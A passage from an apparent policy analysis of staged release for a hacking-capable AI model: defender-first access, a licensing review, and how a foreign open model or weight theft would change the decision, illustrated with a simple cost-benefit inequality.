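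The developer chooses the 200 organisations by how much damage an attack on them could do, and includes some in allied countries. These organisations get hosted access with fewer filters, but not the weights. Organisations that respond to attacks can apply for emergency access in advance. At Commey's baseline rates, the five months before release give defenders about a 55 per cent chance of installing protection before attackers have the model. The developer could raise that chance by paying for patches.

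In June the authority checks that the weights match the version the testers examined, repeats the retraining with any newer methods and looks at how many important flaws remain unpatched. It also compares the model with the open models available by then. If it approves, the developer can publish the weights and temporarily withhold any new method of coordinating agents, though withholding it would probably add little.

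A foreign company could disrupt the schedule by publishing an open model that is equally good at hacking. AISI found in mid-2026 that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag is counted from the start of defender access in February, such a model would appear between June and September, possibly during the licence decision. If it appeared on 10 June, attackers could download it, so there would be little point in refusing the licence because of the American model's hacking ability, or in continuing the wait for its last three weeks.

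If the foreign model appeared in March instead, the head start would end before many defenders had finished. Limiting the American model to 200 organisations would no longer hold attackers back and would leave other defenders worse equipped than their attackers. The developer should then open hosted access to everyone at once and ask for an early licence decision. If the foreign model appeared in January, none of the later steps would delay attackers much, but defenders would need access to a comparable model even more urgently.

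The remaining steps would still affect some people. Opportunists might be unable to run the foreign model if it needed 64 accelerators, but able to run the American one on a single machine. The authority would then still have a reason to hold back the American weights. But waiting would hurt a government agency or defence contractor whose rules forbid Chinese models, because each further week would leave it without a model as capable as the one its attackers could use. A foreign model that is equally good at hacking may also be much worse at biology, so the authority could not skip the biology part of its review.

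Theft would change the decision less than a foreign release would. If a spy agency stole the weights in March, it would have the model, but opportunists would not. For a case where a state adversary already has a substitute, Commey gives a simple test. Publishing with safeguards is better than continued control if

extra defence + other benefits − extra misuse > ρ × one-time loss

The terms on the left are yearly amounts, and ρ is the discount rate. Suppose extra defence is worth 0.3, other benefits are worth 0.2, the one-time loss is 0.4 and ρ is 0.35, so the right side is 0.14. After a theft, publication would still give opportunists something new, so extra misuse might be 0.4. The left side would then be 0.1, which is less than 0.14, so the developer should keep the weights private. After a foreign open release, extra misuse might be only 0.1. The left side would then be 0.4, which is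 more than 0.14, so the developer should publish.

Either event could happen partway through the schedule, so the developer and the authority should agree in January on what would make them reconsider it. Commey's triggers include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and defenders' failure to install the protection they promised.
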